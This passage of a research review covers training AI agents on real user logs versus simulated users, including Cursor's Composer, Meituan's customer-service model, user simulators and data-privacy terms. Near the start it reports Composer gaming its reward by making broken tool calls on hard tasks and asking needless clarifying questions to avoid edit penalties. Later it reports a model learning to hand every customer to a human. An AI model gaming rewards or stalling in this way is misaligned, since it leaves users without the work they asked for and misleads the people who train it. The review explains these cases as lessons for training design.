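Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so broken calls never received a negative reward. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. When ordinary attempts at a hard task usually fail, training makes them less likely, which makes broken calls more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

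In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because the reward could not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Suppose a risky edit earns −0.2 on average and a question earns 0. Asking then always scores higher on average, even when the request is clear. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the team had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Like Meta's reward for hearts, which made questions rarer, Composer's original reward did not measure whether a question was useful.

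Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are less likely to succeed in live training than in simulation, because people who need working code won't tolerate them. That is plausible for a programmer who asks for an edit and gets a broken tool call. It is less plausible for personal advice, where users may reward the exploit itself. Even at Cursor, the company detected the drop in edits through its own monitoring.

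Cursor still does most of its training in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that closely imitate real sessions. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered, with additional rewards for style and communication. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so live training mainly supplies the real user that simulation lacks.

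### Old logs compared with a model's own failures

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model for food-delivery customer service. The team first trained the model on logs from the existing system. When it went live, user satisfaction was 4.6 percentage points lower than with GPT-5.4. In separate test conversations with simulated users, inspection found faults in 6.42 percent of the new model's conversations and 4.60 percent of GPT-5.4's.

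The logs covered only the situations that GPT-5.4 got into, and the new model made different mistakes that led to other situations. The team therefore had an outside language model inspect the new model's conversations around the clock. When it confirmed a failure that was the new model's own fault, the system cut the conversation at the first wrong decision, wrote a correction and trained the model to decide better at that point. After five rounds, the share of faulty test conversations had fallen to 1.97 percent. Real users' satisfaction was 0.3 points higher with the second-to-last version than with GPT-5.4, and 1.7 points higher with the last version.

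This is good evidence that old logs left a gap, but it is a company's account of its own product. The main results also don't separate the effect of fresh data from that of five more rounds of careful correction. A language model, rather than users' ratings, identified what to fix, so the result supports collecting conversations from a live product more than it supports rewarding users' approval.

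Meituan's logs also become outdated when the company changes its rules. For example, a refund that was correct to offer in spring may be wrong to offer in autumn. Jiang and colleagues keep the old examples but include the rules that applied at the time, so the model learns to follow whatever rules it is given. Users' expectations also change, but developers can't include them in the same way because nobody writes them down.

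### How many conversations a simulator needs

A developer can get more use out of a limited set of logs by training a simulated user on it, as Suh and colleagues did for the assistant that people preferred. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) measured how a simulator's realism depends on the amount of training data, using simulators trained on 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 sessions with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot.

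In the table, MAUVE measures how closely the overall mix of simulated messages matches that of real messages, with 1 being a perfect match. The share of distinct word pairs is lower when a user repeats phrases. The last column shows how closely the error rates of 14 chatbots with simulated users tracked their error rates with real users.

| Simulated user | MAUVE | Distinct word pairs | Correlation with real error rates |
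|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.121 | 65% | 0.63 |
| Trained on 10,000 sessions | 0.936 | 76% | n/a |
| Trained on 40,000 sessions | 0.919 | 78% | n/a |
| Trained on 160,000 sessions | 0.944 | 73% | 0.53 |
| The same, after two rounds of DIAL | 0.984 | 82% | 0.82 |
| Real users | n/a | 87% | n/a |

Training the simulator on sixteen times as much data barely changed its MAUVE score, and the largest dataset made it more repetitive. Fewer than 10,000 sessions might have been enough, but the team didn't test this.

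Further training on the same data helped more. In each round of DIAL, a classifier learns to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and DPO then trains the simulator to favor messages that the classifier scores as more human. Two rounds raised the correlation with real error rates from 0.53 to 0.82. Before those rounds, the trained simulator predicted errors no better than the prompted one, despite a far higher MAUVE score. The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 14 chatbots, and the team did not use the simulators to train an assistant.

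Small models can benefit from real data too. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that models with at most a billion parameters, trained on real customer conversations, seemed much more realistic than a prompted GPT-4o mini. But data alone is not enough to match real conversations, which Gul and colleagues report still lead their best simulator by 28.2 percent on naturalness.

### Real openings and repeated attempts

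Taking only the first message from a log and simulating the rest needs less real data. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read a real opening message from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M and infer who might have written it. The model then invents a task and background facts for that person. A simulated user gradually reveals these to an agent working on the task and corrects the agent's mistakes.

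The team trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,300 of these conversations. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of replayed logs, in which real users' messages followed a fixed script.

| Training data | Overall score on 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 76.2% |
| Replayed real conversations | 75.6% |
| Simulated conversations from real openings | 80.3% |

Logged conversations also become outdated when they are replayed with a new agent, because the user's messages were replies to the old one. If the old agent forgot a file, the user's next message asks for it, which makes no sense if the new agent included the file. A simulated user can respond to what the new agent did.

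However, the test favoured simulation. A second language model played the user, a third judged the results, and the tasks required information to be revealed gradually, as in the training conversations. On separate tasks from an independent benchmark, this model gained only 1.4 points.

A single piece of feedback can also help score many attempts. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an agent does a task once for the user and gets one piece of feedback. It later repeats the task in saved copies of the environment. The new attempts are scored with a rubric based on the original attempt and its feedback. In the nurse's case, the complaint could become a rule that the letter must mention the licence, and the agent could practise on dozens of new drafts. If the user was mistaken, the mistake would affect the score of every new draft.

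The training method matters when there are few examples. Meituan's agent broke down after ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of corrections. Preference optimisation taught it to hand customers to a human immediately, so it passed only 15.1 percent of simulated cases. The company adopted a method that kept the pass rate at 94.1 percent by training the model on its own responses, with a copy of the model that has seen the correction as the teacher.

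### Mixing real and synthetic data

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data of equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison costs \$1.30 and a synthetic one on helpfulness about one cent, so \$1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three small models on each kind of data, and an LLM judge compared the models' responses with reference answers.

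Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to \$1,000, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. Results with human data kept improving as spending rose. At \$13,000, they beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but they never caught up on summarisation.

Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. One model's win rate on summaries fell from 41 percent to 20 percent after training on 230 human comparisons, and it needed about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

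Combining human and synthetic data didn't help. The team spent 95 to 99 percent of a \$13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. On summaries, the versions of Llama trained on the mix won 52 to 56 percent of comparisons, compared with 59 percent for human data alone and 72 percent for the best synthetic run.

These results may not carry over to interaction logs. The human data came from annotators and Reddit users, and a company with a product pays much less than \$1.30 for each reaction. An LLM judge may also favour models trained on another LLM's choices.

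Mixing real and synthetic data worked well in speech recognition. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) added real recordings from banking to 54 hours of synthetic speech. The error rate fell from 22.1 percent with no real speech to 15.5 percent with 5 hours, 14.0 percent with 10 hours and 12.6 percent with 54 hours. The first 5 hours gave about 70 percent of the total improvement. However, each recording has a correct transcript, which makes it a much cleaner signal than a thumbs-up. None of these studies shows how the accuracy of a satisfaction reward model, measured against users' own ratings, changes as real data is added.

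### When synthetic people are too predictable

A developer with no user logs might try to train a simulated user on synthetic replies. Wu and Khatua spent about a month trying this at Stanford before switching to real data, as they describe in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* They asked language models to comment on a Reddit post about whether politics and social media ruin people's lives. With better prompts, the models took sides but gave much the same reasons each time. Real commenters mocked the post, responded with personal emotion or analysed why Reddit had become political.

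They then trained one simulator on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones. The reward was the similarity in meaning between the simulator's reply and the one in the data. This reward rose steadily in training on the synthetic replies but barely moved on the real ones.

To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how much probability another model, Qwen3-8B, gave to each kind of text. Replies written by GPT-4o mini were about as predictable to Qwen as its own writing, while human replies were less predictable and much more varied. They conclude that training on synthetic replies mostly teaches a simulator to write the way language models already do.

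The reward on real data may also have stayed flat because a post can draw many reasonable replies, so even a perfect simulator's reply would often differ from the one in the dataset. The paper doesn't report how well the simulator trained on synthetic replies imitated real people. The experiment is therefore better evidence against judging a simulator by its progress on synthetic data than against using such data at all. The paper suggests that a small amount of real data might guide the production of more varied synthetic text.

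The group's later work used only real data. *HumanLM* (2026) trains simulators to infer the state of mind behind a reply, and tests them on six datasets of real people's responses. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) found a similar lack of variety in synthetic counselling conversations, where the simulated counsellors relied mainly on two strategies and seldom made small talk or talked about themselves.

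### Who is in the public collections

Researchers without a product of their own mostly use three collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that people had with 25 models in 2023, on a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots. ShareLM combines existing collections with conversations that volunteers donate through a browser extension.

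Most of these conversations are with models that companies have since replaced. A later release of WildChat is larger and somewhat newer, but its complaints are still about older versions of ChatGPT, and many will concern faults that current models no longer have. The logs also contain little of the long agent work that people now do. In the 16,000 agent sessions that Lv and colleagues analysed, conversations with more than one user message averaged 99 tool calls, and users explicitly corrected the agent in 38.7 percent of those conversations. Half of the 16,000 sessions came from private logs.

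People who agree to share their conversations are probably more interested in AI than other users and more likely to keep their most private problems out of the chat. What users approve of and what benefits them conflict most often in conversations about health and relationships, which are also the hardest to publish. Zhu and colleagues, for example, had users' consent for research but have not released the transcripts because the content is too sensitive.

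### When companies may train on conversations

Companies with a product can get newer data, subject to their terms and the law. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub trains on the prompts, responses and code snippets of individual Copilot users from 24 April 2026 unless they opt out. Opting out stops collection from that point on. Business and enterprise accounts are exempt. GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may use snippets that users send to Copilot while working in one.

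European data-protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data. For users in the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that this basis can cover developing AI models if the data is necessary and people's rights don't outweigh the company's interest. Whether a company meets these conditions has to be assessed case by case.

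Cursor may train on customers' data, including prompts, code and actions in the editor, only when Privacy Mode is off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor's help pages say that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can enforce it. Half of users had it on in May 2025, according to company documentation quoted by Willison (2025).

These rules protect users only if companies actually keep the data separate. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal inquiry at Cursor in 2026, around the time of its acquisition.

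### Whose satisfaction is missing

Opt-outs and exemptions remove some groups far more than others. A reward model for a coding agent may learn mostly from individuals, because company teams are exempt or have privacy settings on by default. Suppose half of the users work in teams and half alone, and the developer is choosing between two styles of response:

| | Careful, small edits | Fast, complete rewrites |
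|---|---|---|
| Team users satisfied | 80% | 50% |
| Individual users satisfied | 50% | 70% |
| All users satisfied | 65% | 60% |

Small edits satisfy more people overall. If the logs contain only individual users, the reward model will learn to score rewrites higher, and collecting ten times as many logs will only reinforce this error. If a few team members share their data, the developer can give their reactions more weight, but they may differ from their colleagues.

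Privacy filters also remove information from the conversations that remain. GitHub uses filters to remove sensitive data, and *Evaluating Customer Simulators* warns that replacing personal details in its data may have made the conversations seem less realistic. A filter might remove the hospital's name and the licence details from the nurse's complaint. The reward model could still learn that the user was unhappy, but not that the letter had left out a required qualification.

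Developers can fill some of these gaps by recruiting people from the missing groups and asking them to rate responses to their own tasks. The planning study described earlier needed only 90 people. A panel of that size is far too small for training like Cursor's, but a developer without a product could afford one to check whether a reward model works for people absent from the logs.
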